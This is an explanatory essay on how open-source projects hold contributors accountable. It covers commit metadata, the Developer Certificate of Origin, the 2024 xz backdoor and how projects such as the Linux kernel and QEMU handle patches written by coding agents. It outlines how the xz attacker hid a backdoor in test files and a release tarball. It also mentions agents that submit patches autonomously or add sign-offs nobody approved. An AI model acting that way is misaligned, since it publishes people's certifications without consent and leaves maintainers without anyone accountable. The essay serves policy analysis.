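# Accountability when autonomous coding agents contribute to shared software infrastructure

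## How is anyone held responsible for a change to shared software?

Shared software infrastructure is the open-source code, package registries and build systems that many other programs depend on. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code under the terms of a public licence, and in most projects anyone may also propose a change to the shared version. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, accepts or rejects the proposal. Some maintainers work for large companies, while others are unpaid hobbyists looking after libraries that run on servers around the world.

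By 2026 some of these offers came from coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work over many steps, including editing files, running tests and submitting the result. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, argue that open-source projects wrote their rules for a legally accountable person who can vouch for where code came from and answer a reviewer's questions. Judging that argument requires knowing what the rules record about a person and how much of that record anyone checks. Projects check less than an outsider might expect, even for human contributors.

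### From an author's computer to a project

Suppose that a programmer, Ana, finds that a compression library crashes when it opens an empty file. She writes a three-line fix.

Ana first saves her fix as a commit in Git, the program that most open-source projects use to keep their history. A commit holds the change, a message explaining it, dates, a checksum that identifies it, and the names of an author and a committer. According to Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, the author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it. If a core member of the project applies Ana's fix, she is credited as the author and the core member as the committer.

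Both fields hold whatever text the user enters. Git's FAQ recommends a personal name, usually a given name and a family name, and adds that this setting doesn't affect authentication. Ana could type someone else's name. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains that this makes it hard for other people to be confident that a commit came from the person it names.

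GitHub, a platform that hosts many of these projects, offers cryptographic signatures as a remedy. Ana signs the commit with a private key that only she should hold, GitHub checks the signature against a public key on her account, and the commit then carries the label "Verified". The label has limits, which GitHub's *About commit signature verification* sets out:

- Bots can sign commits too, and GitHub marks their valid signatures as verified.
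- The label stays in place after the owner revokes the key, because GitHub records the result once and does not check again.
- One common way of merging a pull request, "rebase and merge", creates modified copies of the commits. The copies carry no verification, since GitHub does not have the contributor's key.
- Where the author and the committer differ, a signature may not show that the author consented.

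A valid signature is good evidence that the committer had access to the key, but it does not establish that the committer is the person named, or a person at all.

### The sign-off and the Developer Certificate of Origin

Many projects also ask contributors to end the commit message with a "Signed-off-by" line that gives a name and an email address. The line is not a cryptographic signature. Git adds it when the user passes a command-line option, and the developers of Git note that its meaning depends on the project. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contributors use it to certify a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

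The DCO came out of litigation over Linux involving a company called SCO, which in 2004 was claiming to own some of the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had helped to rebut the claims. In his proposal of 23 May, Torvalds (2004), in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission* complained about having to search mailing-list archives from 1992. For one disputed file, the best evidence that the work was original was how bad the bugs in the first version were. He wanted people to make a record at the time, so that nobody would have to reconstruct it ten years later.

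Torvalds cared more about who had passed a patch along than about who had first written it. Most patches reached him through the maintainers of particular parts of the kernel, of whom there were about 25, according to Lyman's *Linux kernel developers to log their trust*. He trusted a patch because he trusted the person who sent it to him, often without knowing who had written it. When a bug appeared, he wanted to see that maintainer's name, since the original developer might no longer be active. Under his plan, everyone who passed a patch along would add a line, and these lines would document what he called a "chain of trust".

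The first version of the DCO gave the signer three alternatives. The signer certifies that:

- he or she created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence; or
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, carries a suitable open-source licence permitting the submission; or
- another person who had certified one of these things supplied it directly, and the signer has not modified it.

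Version 1.1 of the Developer Certificate of Origin, which appears in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, adds a clause in which the signer agrees that the contribution is public and that the project may keep a record of it indefinitely, including personal details.

Torvalds wrote that the sign-off was "not about proving authorship" and that he did not want it to replace digital signatures. When a correspondent suggested that sending a patch could count as agreement, Torvalds refused, writing that "we want your name to show up". He conceded that contributors had implied all of this before and that the sign-off only made it explicit. eWeek's *Torvalds Changes How Code Can Be Contributed to Linux* (2004) reported that the new process accepted contributions only from individuals who acknowledged their right to make them.

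The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) covers the right to submit code, but does not promise that the code works or is harmless. The Linux kernel's developers also require a "known identity" and refuse anonymous contributions, but ordinary contributors do not show a document to prove their names. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now allows only humans to certify the DCO.

Some projects use a contributor licence agreement (CLA) instead of the DCO or alongside it. A CLA is a contract in which a contributor, or the contributor's employer, grants a stated licence to the organisation behind the project. People usually sign a CLA once, but add a DCO sign-off to each patch. A CLA gives the organisation a named party to an agreement, which is more than the line of text that a sign-off adds to a commit. Manita and Amari still group CLAs with the DCO, because both depend on someone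 who can make a legally meaningful promise.

### Review and merging

Ana now submits her fix. On GitHub, she opens a pull request, a proposed change with a public page where others can comment. For the kernel, she would email the patch as plain text to the responsible maintainers and a public mailing list, so that reviewers could quote individual lines and reply to them. Both methods record her account name or email address and archive the conversation.

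That conversation is a large part of how Ana is held responsible for her change. Under the kernel's rules she must respond to review comments, and contributors who ignore reviewers can expect to be ignored in return. If a question doesn't lead to a code change, she should still add an explanation for the next reviewer. Her commit message should make sense years later to a competent reader who has forgotten the original discussion. These rules assume that Ana knows why she made the change and will still be around when the first reply arrives, which typically takes two or three weeks.

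Until recently, a patch was also evidence of its author's effort. Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you* that before AI tools spread, preparing a contribution took time and some engagement with the project, and many attempts were never submitted. A maintainer who received even a weak patch could therefore infer that its author had made an effort and might be worth encouraging. The difficulty of the task made this effort necessary, although no rule required it.

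Kernel reviewers record their opinions in tags that include their names. "Acked-by" records approval by someone who neither wrote nor forwarded the patch, often the maintainer of the affected code, and it may apply to only part of the change. "Tested-by" means that the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by" is the strongest of these tags because it commits the reviewer to a written statement. Reviewers who use it state that they have carried out a technical review, have raised any concerns with the submitter and are satisfied with the response, and believe that the change is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it. They also state that they give no warranty that the code will work, unless they say otherwise elsewhere.

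The author copies the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags into later versions of the patch, and should remove them if the patch has changed substantially. An author could invent a tag, and the main way to catch this is for the supposed reviewer or anyone else to check the public archive.

If a maintainer accepts Ana's fix and applies the patch by hand, Git records that maintainer as the committer. In the kernel, the maintainer also signs off, and the order of the sign-offs should match the route the patch actually took. If the fix causes a new bug, developers can search the history for the commit that introduced it and cite that commit in a "Fixes" tag on the repair.

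### Release and installation

Few users get merged code directly from the repository. A maintainer first makes a release by picking a version number, packing the source into an archive called a tarball, and often signing the archive. The signature identifies the packager's key but does not show that the package matches the public repository. In many projects the two differ for a harmless reason: the maintainer's tools add generated files during packaging. Someone who has read every commit may therefore not have read everything in the release. Signed build records are a newer attempt to link a release to its source.

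Distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble thousands of programs into a complete operating system, then take the archive, sometimes alter the code, build it and publish a package. A user who runs an update receives Ana's fix along with many others, but would have to look for her name. The user trusts the distribution to have chosen its sources well, and the distribution relies on a maintainer's judgement of Ana, which may be based entirely on her emails.

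### Four meanings of accountability

Accountability can mean at least four things: tracing a change to its source, getting an explanation for it, getting the problem fixed, and imposing a sanction. The mechanisms for accountability support some of these better than others. Suppose Ana's fix stops the crash but corrupts very large files.

Shared software projects are good at tracing who made a change. The version history leads from a bug to a commit, and from the commit to an author, a committer and perhaps a chain of sign-offs. The trace is reliable only if those names are accurate.

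Ana is the one to explain the change, if she still answers her email. If she doesn't, the project has to rely on her commit message, the archived discussion and whatever the maintainer remembers. Torvalds prefers to see a maintainer's name because authors leave, and the person who vouched for the patch is more likely to still be there.

A maintainer can undo a change without Ana's help by using Git's revert command, which adds a new commit reversing the old one and keeps both in the history. This makes mistakes easy to undo when someone notices them early. But the work of repair falls to the maintainers and the distributions, because the DCO does not oblige a contributor to come back and help.

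Sanctions are mostly social. Maintainers can refuse Ana's next patch or take away her access, and a hosting platform can suspend her account. These measures matter much more to a person who has built a reputation under one name and wants to keep it than to someone who can start again under another.

### The xz backdoor of 2024

An attack on XZ Utils tested each of these, and everyone presumed that the contributor was human. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools, and many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years as a hobby.

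According to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. From April 2022 other correspondents began to complain about slow progress and to press the maintainer, Collin, to hand the project over. He replied that his capacity was limited and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Many of the correspondents' addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the attacker likely created them to push Collin into giving Tan more control. By 30 December 2022 Tan could merge changes directly, and in March 2023 made a release. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

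On 23 February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, code that gives an attacker secret access, and hid it in binary files that looked like test data. The project had long kept such files, many without readable source, so a reviewer had little reason to study new ones closely. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its tarball contained an altered build script, absent from the repository, that inserted the backdoor when a distribution built its package. On affected systems the attacker could then run commands through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, without logging in. The backdoor reached OpenSSH indirectly, because Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with another library that used liblzma.

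Debian added the release to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and to "testing" on 5 March, and Fedora shipped it in pre-release versions. The developer Andres Freund then noticed that remote logins on Debian test installations were using too much processor time. On his machine, a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, uncovering an attack that review and release signing had both missed, and published a warning on 29 March. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the compromised versions had luckily not yet spread widely.

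The xz backdoor was traced within days, but only to an account. Collin (2024), in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both compromised tarballs. Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's system, but thought this the less likely explanation because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Cox's timeline doesn't name a real person behind "Jia Tan", and no one seems to have been publicly identified since.

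Tan had always provided explanations. On replacing the malicious test files on 9 March, Tan wrote in the commit message that the change would make the files easier to reproduce. This reason was plausible, but it concealed a repair to the backdoor. A contributor's ability to answer questions is evidence of competence but of little else.

Other people had to repair the damage. Debian returned to an older version and stopped its builds to rebuild the machines that ran them. Collin re-examined the project's commits from December 2022 onwards, and his notes on the project's site, Tukaani, show how tedious this was. He found that a single full stop in a build file had disabled the detection of a security feature. Git lists Collin as the committer of that change, and Cox thinks he probably missed it. The notes also show how loosely even honest developers treat the author field. The commits were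 unsigned, and the two maintainers had sometimes agreed to record work under each other's names, though Collin saw no sign of fraud in this. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the disclosure.

GitHub imposed the only visible sanction, suspending the accounts of both Tan and Collin. It restored Collin's on 2 April. Tan's name was invented, so whoever used it lost only that identity.

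Stricter paperwork would probably not have helped. Tan wrote the malicious code and had the right to license it, so Tan could have truthfully certified the DCO for it. The kernel's requirement of a known identity might not have kept Tan out either, because Tan had become "known" in the only sense that the process could check. On 20 March, nine days before the disclosure, Collin sent the kernel's developers a patch that listed both himself and Tan as maintainers of the kernel's xz code.

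This was one attack by someone unusually patient, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical. But it shows that false names, exhausted maintainers and releases that nobody reads in full all existed before agents arrived, so a failure of that kind after an agent's patch is weak evidence against agents as such. The attacker had to do more than two years of mostly useful work. If agents change anything basic here, it seems most likely to be the need for that work, for the reason Robles and German give.

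### Four ways AI can be involved

"AI contribution" covers very different arrangements, and Manita and Amari regard lumping them together as the most common source of error in policy. They distinguish four modes. Applied to Ana's fix, they look like this:

- AI-assisted: Ana writes the fix, uses an AI tool as an aid, and remains responsible for the result.
- AI-generated: an AI system writes the substance of the fix, and Ana submits it for people to review.
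- Semi-autonomous: an agent finds the crash, edits the code and runs the tests, and Ana decides whether to submit the result.
- Autonomous: an agent opens the pull request, or posts an issue or comment, without a person meaningfully approving that particular action.

The modes do not form a single scale, because "AI-generated" describes who wrote the code, while the last two describe who controls its submission. One patch can be both AI-generated and semi-autonomous. The classification also depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. If Ana approves forty patches in an hour without opening them, she has formally controlled each submission, but it is hard to say which mode she is in. Manita and Amari note a similar ambiguity in the European Union's AI Act, which does not define the line between real oversight and rubber-stamping.

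In the first three modes a person still submits the patch, so tracing is no better or worse than before. Explanation is less reliable, because Ana may be unable to account for code she did not write. In the fourth mode there may be no person submitting the patch. The agent still has an account, its commits still have the author and committer fields filled in, and GitHub can label them "Verified" if they are signed with a suitable key. But Git has no field for the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and controls its accounts.

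## Who can sign for a patch that an agent wrote?

The sign-off is the one line of a commit where somebody vouches for the code, so it is the obvious place for an operator's name. Suppose an agent found Ana's crash and wrote the three-line fix, and the project requires a DCO sign-off on every commit. Whether Ana can truthfully sign depends on what the sign-off certifies.

Someone who signs off on a patch is making a fairly modest statement. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, describes the certificate in its guide *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* as a one-way assertion by an individual, which is not a contract and grants no licence. The signer asserts that clause (a), (b) or (c) is true of the patch, without having to say which, and also accepts clause (d). A patch written by an agent raises a difficulty under each clause.

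### Clause (a): "created in whole or in part by me"

Under clause (a), the signer certifies that she created at least part of the contribution and has the right to submit it under the project's licence. If Ana wrote a test and the agent wrote the fix, she created part of the patch. That is harder to say if she only typed "fix the crash on empty files".

Ana is more like someone who asked a colleague for a patch than someone who used a tool, and few people would say that she had created her colleague's work. Another view is that the agent is a tool, and people create things with tools. Programmers have long submitted code that a script altered, and nobody credits the script. The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, accept this reasoning for some tools. QEMU's *Code provenance* does not count a spelling checker or a search-and-replace command as a code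 generator, because it applies a fixed procedure to inputs that the user specified. Ana's instruction, however, leaves nearly everything open, and a second run of the same agent might produce a different fix.

Developers have disagreed about where to draw the line between these two cases. QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, a proposed amendment, would have allowed AI output with "limited creative content", such as mechanical transformations. Tsirkin (2026), in *code-provenance*, wanted to accept code whose creative part was clearly specific to QEMU and so must have come from the prompt. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied that this was a lot broader than he would like to permit.

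The DCO does not define "created", and one response is to give the word little weight. Bonzini (2026) argued in *docs/devel* that the certificate concerns the submitter's legal right to contribute the code, not "creative expression", which is consistent with Torvalds's remark that the sign-off was not about proving authorship. On this reading, the sign-off depends almost entirely on the second claim, the right to submit, and Ana knows less about that right than she would with her own code. When she writes a fix herself, her right usually comes from owning it or from her employer's permission. Her right to submit the agent's fix depends on the tool's terms and on nobody else owning its output.

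### Clause (b): earlier work under a suitable licence

Programmers rely on clause (b) when they adapt, say, a function from another project. They know which project it was and can look up the licence.

Ana does not know what the agent's fix builds on. The model behind the agent learned from a very large body of code, and its output may be new, may resemble thousands of programs in a way nobody could object to, or may closely reproduce one of them. She can truthfully say that she knows of no problem. However, the words "to the best of my knowledge" presuppose a signer who knows something about the earlier work, and Ana can't check the licence of a program she can't name. If the agent copies code from a website during the task and logs the source, she can check that source as she would if she had copied the code herself, but the log will not cover what the model learned in training.

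### Clause (c): a patch from "some other person"

Clause (c) requires that another person has already certified the patch. An agent is not a legal person, and Manita and Amari point out that agents have no legal standing to make warranties. The company that supplies the agent is a legal person, but it has certified nothing about this patch. Ana therefore can't use clause (c) for code from her agent.

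If Ana signs under clause (a) and sends in the fix, the maintainer can rely on her certification under clause (c), even though a machine wrote the code. The maintainer's signature is then about as reliable as hers. If the agent submits the fix without a human certification, the maintainer has none to rely on and would have to certify clause (a) or (b) personally. The Linux Foundation describes a comparable procedure for human work, in which a contributor merges commits that lacked sign-offs and documents a certification for them separately.

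### Clause (d): the public record

In clause (d), the signer agrees to a permanent public record that includes their personal details. The Linux Foundation says this helps establish what contributors can reasonably expect, especially given privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. If an agent puts Ana's name and email address into a commit without asking her, it publishes those details under an agreement she never made.

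Someone reading the record years later will see Ana's name and address in the same form whether she wrote the patch, read it or never saw it. The line also doesn't show which clause she relied on. A separate disclosure label could at least show that she used an AI tool, but *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel's developers have dropped their requirement for one.

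### The kernel's human-only rule

The Linux kernel's developers have decided who signs without deciding which clause an agent's patch falls under. As of November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add Signed-off-by tags, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter has four duties:

- to review all AI-generated code;
- to ensure that it complies with the licensing requirements;
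- to add his or her own sign-off; and
- to take full responsibility for the contribution.

The rule's wording has not changed since an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation, which also had a section on AI labels that is now gone. The current version adds a procedure for assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and commit it with a detailed message but no sign-off. It should state what it could not build or test, and leave the result for a person to review. It "must never send anything itself", so only a human may sign or send the patch.

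In other respects, the Linux kernel developers treat AI as one more tool. Their *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* start from the fact that contributors have long used tools to generate patches. The developers direct contributors first to the DCO, because its rules "have covered many tool-generated contributions", and ask them to understand their entire submission and be ready to answer review comments.

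"Full responsibility" goes well beyond the DCO, which covers only origin and licence. It gives maintainers a person to question and, if necessary, to stop trusting. Whether that person would also have to pay for damage is a separate legal matter. But the rule can't supply facts that the person lacks. Ana must ensure that the licensing is in order, but she has no reliable way to check it for the agent's three lines.

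### Four ways the sign-off can get there

If Ana reads the fix, understands it and signs, she has done what the kernel's developers ask. Her signature shows that a person examined the change and chose to take responsibility for it. Her careful reading greatly strengthens answerability, the ability and duty to explain and correct a change. It tells her little about the code's provenance, because copied code looks much like any other. Her claim to have created the fix is also debatable if she only gave the agent the instruction.

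Now suppose Ana signs without opening the file. This makes little difference to whether the certificate is true, because the DCO doesn't require her to read the code, and reading it wouldn't change whether anyone else has a claim on it. But she has broken the kernel's rule, and she can't give a reviewer any reasons for the change. Her signature still has some value, since she chose to attach her name and can lose her standing over it. However, a maintainer would have to ask her questions to find out whether she studied the patch for an hour or never opened it.

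The agent might also add the line itself, using the name and address that Ana has configured in Git. People often automate their sign-offs, and QEMU gives its contributors shortcuts for two text editors and a command that signs every commit on a branch at once. An automatic sign-off can still be meaningful if Ana decided to certify this patch. If she reviewed it and told the agent to sign, the agent only typed the line for her, though the kernel's rule would still forbid it. If she told the agent last month to sign everything, she was certifying code that did not yet exist. The Linux Foundation describes the DCO as a statement that a developer makes at the time of the contribution, and a standing instruction does not fit that description well. If she gave no instruction at all, the line records a statement she never made.

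Automated checks won't detect any of this. The DCO bot that many GitHub projects use looks for a sign-off in the expected format. QEMU's maintainers must confirm that suitable sign-offs are present and then add their own, but they too see only text. The simplest precaution comes from the kernel's procedure, in which the agent commits without a sign-off and the person adds one after review. Git has a command to add a sign-off to an existing commit.

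Finally, the agent may have submitted the patch from its own account, with no operator whom anyone can find. Any sign-off in the account's name certifies nothing, because no person has made the statement. A member of the project that develops SymPy, a mathematics library, described this gap after an autonomous agent submitted a patch there. Manita and Amari quote the member as writing that the project's policy assumed a responsible human, but with an agent "no human will be held accountable". The code may still be good. A maintainer who wants it can adopt it and certify it personally, or write a new fix for the same bug, which may be quicker for a three-line patch.

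The xz attack suggests that a human signature is not enough to make someone accountable for a patch. QEMU requires an identity that is neither anonymous nor misleading, but it need not be a legal name, so "Jia Tan" would have looked acceptable. That name was no more useful than an agent's account to a project trying to reach somebody afterwards.

### QEMU's refusal and its reversal

In 2025, QEMU's developers concluded from the same certificate that they had to decline any contribution they knew or suspected included AI output. They reasoned that a contributor must fully understand the copyright and licence status of a patch to satisfy the DCO, but the status of AI output was legally unsettled. They found it unclear how anyone could comply with clause (b) or (c) for the output of commonly available tools, and they were unwilling to accept the legal risk. Contributors could still use AI for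 research or debugging.

This is a demanding reading of the DCO, since clause (b) requires signers to certify only to the best of their knowledge. The ban, introduced by QEMU's *docs* patches, was also meant to be provisional, and the patches' cover letter suggested reconsidering it in a few years if the legal uncertainty had shrunk. A procedure for exceptions soon followed, which let contributors explain why they could credibly claim DCO compliance in a particular case. Bonzini acknowledged in *docs/code-provenance* that exceptions would not "solve the AI copyright problem" but would show that the project was comfortable with a position a reasonable contributor could hold.

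In May 2026 Bonzini proposed replacing the ban. He thought the original concern about copied code was still unresolved but the balance of risk had shifted. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. He added that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time. He suggested allowing AI for changes the project could easily remove later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Using AI for core code that other parts depend on would need a maintainer's prior agreement.

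Maydell objected to that last condition, asking why one maintainer should be able to waive the limit if it is meant to reduce the damage when the project has to remove tainted code. Michael Tsirkin, who made the earlier proposal on prompts, replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. Maydell's objection seems right if the worry is copyright, because a maintainer can volunteer for extra review work, but the whole project bears the cost of a legal dispute.

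QEMU no longer bans all AI-generated code. The ban was still in its documentation in August 2026, but OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report of 7 December, describes new rules that accept such code on certain conditions. Contributors must mark the AI-generated parts with an "AI-used-for:" label, and the developers who submit the code are responsible for it. The rules do not yet allow large changes, on which the community has not reached a consensus. Only a person may open a pull request or write to the maintainers. QEMU and the kernel now largely agree on who signs.

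### Can anyone own the agent's code?

Two copyright questions with conflicting implications underlie this dispute: whether anyone owns code that an agent wrote, and whether someone else already owns it.

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office said so in guidance in March 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed it in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when using an AI system. In January 2025 the Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give the user enough control to be the author, although a person's own additions and edits can qualify for copyright. By that standard Ana probably owns no copyright in a fix she only requested, but may own it in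 the parts she rewrote. Bonzini likewise thought in 2026 that the status of AI output was converging towards "non-copyrightability".

This matters because an open-source licence is a permission from a copyright owner, usually with conditions. If nobody owns the code, there is nothing to license, and anyone may use it without meeting the conditions. Projects with permissive licences would lose little, but copyleft projects such as QEMU could not enforce their main condition on passages that nobody owns, which is that people who distribute modified versions must share the source on the same terms.

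But the lack of an owner is only a small obstacle to contributing the code. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for running data centres, notes in its AI policy that public-domain material is compatible with every open-source licence. The DCO's wording fits awkwardly, because Ana would be certifying a right to submit "under the open source license" something that may need no licence, but no one would be wronged. The question may not arise for a fix as small as hers, since QEMU already excuses secondary authors from signing when their part is too trivial for copyright.

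### The risk of copied code

The more serious risk is that the agent reproduces someone else's code. A model can output passages close to its training material, and the signer may not know. QEMU's developers observed that training only on open-source code would not remove the problem, because some open-source licences are incompatible with QEMU's. In a passage that Bonzini quotes, Red Hat accepts that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored".

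The large foundations regard this as a risk that contributors can manage. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* starts from the principle that communities should develop and review AI-generated code like any other code. Contributors should check that the tool's terms do not restrict the output in ways that conflict with the project's licence. If the output includes third-party material, they should confirm that they have permission to contribute it, and supply notice, attribution and the licence terms. The Linux Foundation points to tools that suppress or flag output resembling third-party code. The Apache Software Foundation, another non-profit host of open-source projects, also concentrates on licensing. Manita and Amari rate both foundations' guidance as comprehensive on licensing, but find no requirement for human oversight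 in either.

This advice is sensible, but the part about third-party material helps only contributors who can recognise such material. A filter that compares output with public code may catch a long verbatim passage, but it is less likely to catch a close paraphrase and cannot detect copying from code that was never public. For this reason, Bonzini rejected attentiveness and oversight as a practical answer and preferred to limit where AI code could go.

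OpenInfra's policy, revised in September 2026, requires an accountable human author who signs off under the DCO, fully understands the work and stands behind it. Contributors must verify their right to submit AI output, as they would for their own work or their employer's, and make sure that the tool's supplier claims no rights in it. The foundation does not accept purely autonomous submissions with no identifiable human, because nobody would be there to maintain the work. It exempts well-documented automated processes, such as release tools and translation updates, if a person or team takes responsibility for them. Such a process seems a sounder basis for a standing authorisation than Ana's instruction to sign everything, because the people in charge know roughly what it will produce.

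### Human contributors can't prove originality either

Defenders of the permissive approach can reasonably reply that no project has ever required proof that a human contributor's code is original. A programmer may half-remember a function from a former employer's private code, or paste an answer from a website and forget where it came from. The DCO was designed for such contributors and requires only an honest statement from them. Demanding certainty about an agent's patch would hold it to a stricter standard than human patches have had to meet.

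This convincingly answers a demand for proof, but it does less to answer the concern about what the signer knows. A human author usually knows whether she had another program's code open while she wrote, so the project learns something from her sign-off that it could not otherwise learn. When she signs for an agent's code, she has no such knowledge, and her statement about its origin adds little to what the maintainer could have guessed. The statement might still be true in nearly every case. How often agents reproduce protected code in patches of ordinary size is an empirical question, and the answer would matter more to this dispute than a closer reading of the DCO.

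The lack of serious legal trouble so far is some evidence that the risk is low, but it covers only a few years, and in the SCO dispute Torvalds went back to records more than a decade old.

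## Can anyone tell that a change came from an agent?

If a court rules years from now that an AI model reproduced someone's protected code, every project that accepted the model's output will want to find it. Sign-offs won't help, because a contributor's sign-off looks the same whether the contributor or an agent wrote the patch. Some projects therefore ask for a disclosure label, a line in the commit message that names the AI tool or at least discloses that one was used. The label also lets maintainers review the patch differently when it arrives. Both uses depend on contributors adding the label, and many don't.

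### What the labels record

Common labels include "Generated-by", which names the tool that produced a contribution, and "Assisted-by", which names a tool that helped a person produce it. The boundary between these two is a matter of judgement, so two honest contributors might label the same patch differently.

Programmers were using the "Co-authored-by" line in commit messages to credit colleagues before coding agents existed, and GitHub displays the colleague's name beside the author's. Some coding agents now add the line with their own name in it, so readers find a program where they expect a person they could write to. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI help but bars them from naming an AI as co-author or adding an "Assisted-by" line, according to a passage from the Linux development news site LWN quoted in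 a message to the kernel's mailing list. Contributors therefore have to disclose AI help outside the commit message.

Suppose Ana had sent an agent's fix to the Linux kernel in May 2026, when its developers still required a label. With invented details, her commit message might have looked like this:

```
lib/compress: fix crash on empty input

The decoder reads the first byte before it checks the length, so an empty file makes it read past the end of the buffer. Checking the length first would prevent this.

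Fixes: 3f9c1e0a7b42 ("lib/compress: simplify header parsing")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6 sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva <ana@example.org>
```

The top line names the affected part of the kernel and summarises the change. The paragraph below gives the reason, and either Ana or the agent may have written it. "Fixes" points to the commit that introduced the bug. On the next line, "Claude" is the AI tool, "claude-opus-4-6" is the model version, and "sparse" is a separate program that checks code for mistakes. The Linux kernel documentation of the time told contributors to leave basic tools such as editors off this line. In the last line, Ana certifies the DCO.

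This line shows that a particular model had some part in the patch, but not how large a part. Ana would have added the same line if the agent had written the whole fix, suggested a variable name or only drafted the explanation. The prompt is missing, so nobody can examine what she asked for. There is also no place to name the operator, so readers will assume that Ana ran the agent, which would be wrong if her employer runs it and she only forwards its patches.

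Some kernel commits name the coding assistants that contributed to them. Bommarito (2026), in *checkpatch*, credits Claude and Codex above his own sign-off for a patch that adds six lines and removes two. The kernel's developers had asked for the "Assisted-by" label, but their script for checking the formatting of patches still expected it to contain a person's name and email address. Bommarito's patch fixed this. Another patch for the same script, *scripts/checkpatch* (2026), has an "Assisted-by" line for Claude, followed by a "Co-developed-by" line and a sign-off for the developer Alex Hung. The kernel's format lists people and tools on different lines, whereas "Co-authored-by" is used for both.

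In July 2026, the kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that a label can also record how an agent was used. He had taught an agent to write labels such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind most coding agents. The label distinguishes writing code from testing it. But the agent writes the label, so a reader has to trust either the agent or a person who checked what it wrote.

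### From a recommendation to a requirement

Manita and Amari trace the "Generated-by" label to the Apache Software Foundation, which recommended it in June 2023 as a voluntary practice. Apache intended the labels for record-keeping, with the idea that release tools might one day collect them into a machine-readable file of the tools behind each release. OpenInfra adopted the label, made it mandatory in a 2025 revision of its policy, and added "Assisted-by" for lighter use. Manita and Amari find this tightening notable because people usually expect a rule to weaken as other organisations copy it.

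They give OpenInfra's disclosure rule five out of five, a mark they reserve for mandatory rules that cover autonomous agents and include some means of verification or enforcement. Apache's recommendation scores two, and the Linux Foundation's guidance, which doesn't address disclosure, scores zero. OpenInfra's top mark seems generous. Reviewers can check a label's form and look harder at the patch that carries it, but they have nothing to check when a label is missing. The kernel's developers ran into this problem within months of adopting their own label.

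### How the kernel got its label

In June 2025 LWN reported that Linux 6.15 contained a patch that an LLM had written in full, including the commit message. The developer Sasha Levin had reviewed and tested the code and submitted it under his own name. He did not label it as LLM-written, and no kernel rule required him to. Levin took responsibility for the patch and spoke about it openly afterwards, but nobody could have told from the commit alone that an LLM had written it.

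The following month Gilbert (2025), in *docs*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Ryabitsev was doubtful because the kernel already accepted plenty of reformatted code, documentation and tests generated by ordinary programs, and nobody labelled those.

Other developers argued about where to put the information. Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review and that a permanent record would be free advertising for the tools. Kees Cook at first wanted to keep tool names out of the labels, but came to think they would be useful if the project ever had to find every patch from one tool. Steve Rostedt hoped to spot patterns in the bugs that a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart was thinking of copyright problems. Most of the developers involved came to favour a permanent record.

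Torvalds doubted that labelling AI-generated patches would help much. When Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, raised the growing problem of "slop", or poor AI-generated patches, Torvalds replied that the people who send it "aren't going to document their patches as such", according to PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop*. If he was right, the label would mostly appear on patches from conscientious people, which need it least.

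The rule came out anyway, with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. A patch from March, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention*, added a mild warning to the general instructions for contributors that leaving out the label "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### The case against the label, and for it

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the disclosure label to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave its maker free advertising and gave developers almost no information. In the same discussion, he said he would prefer no disclosure requirement.

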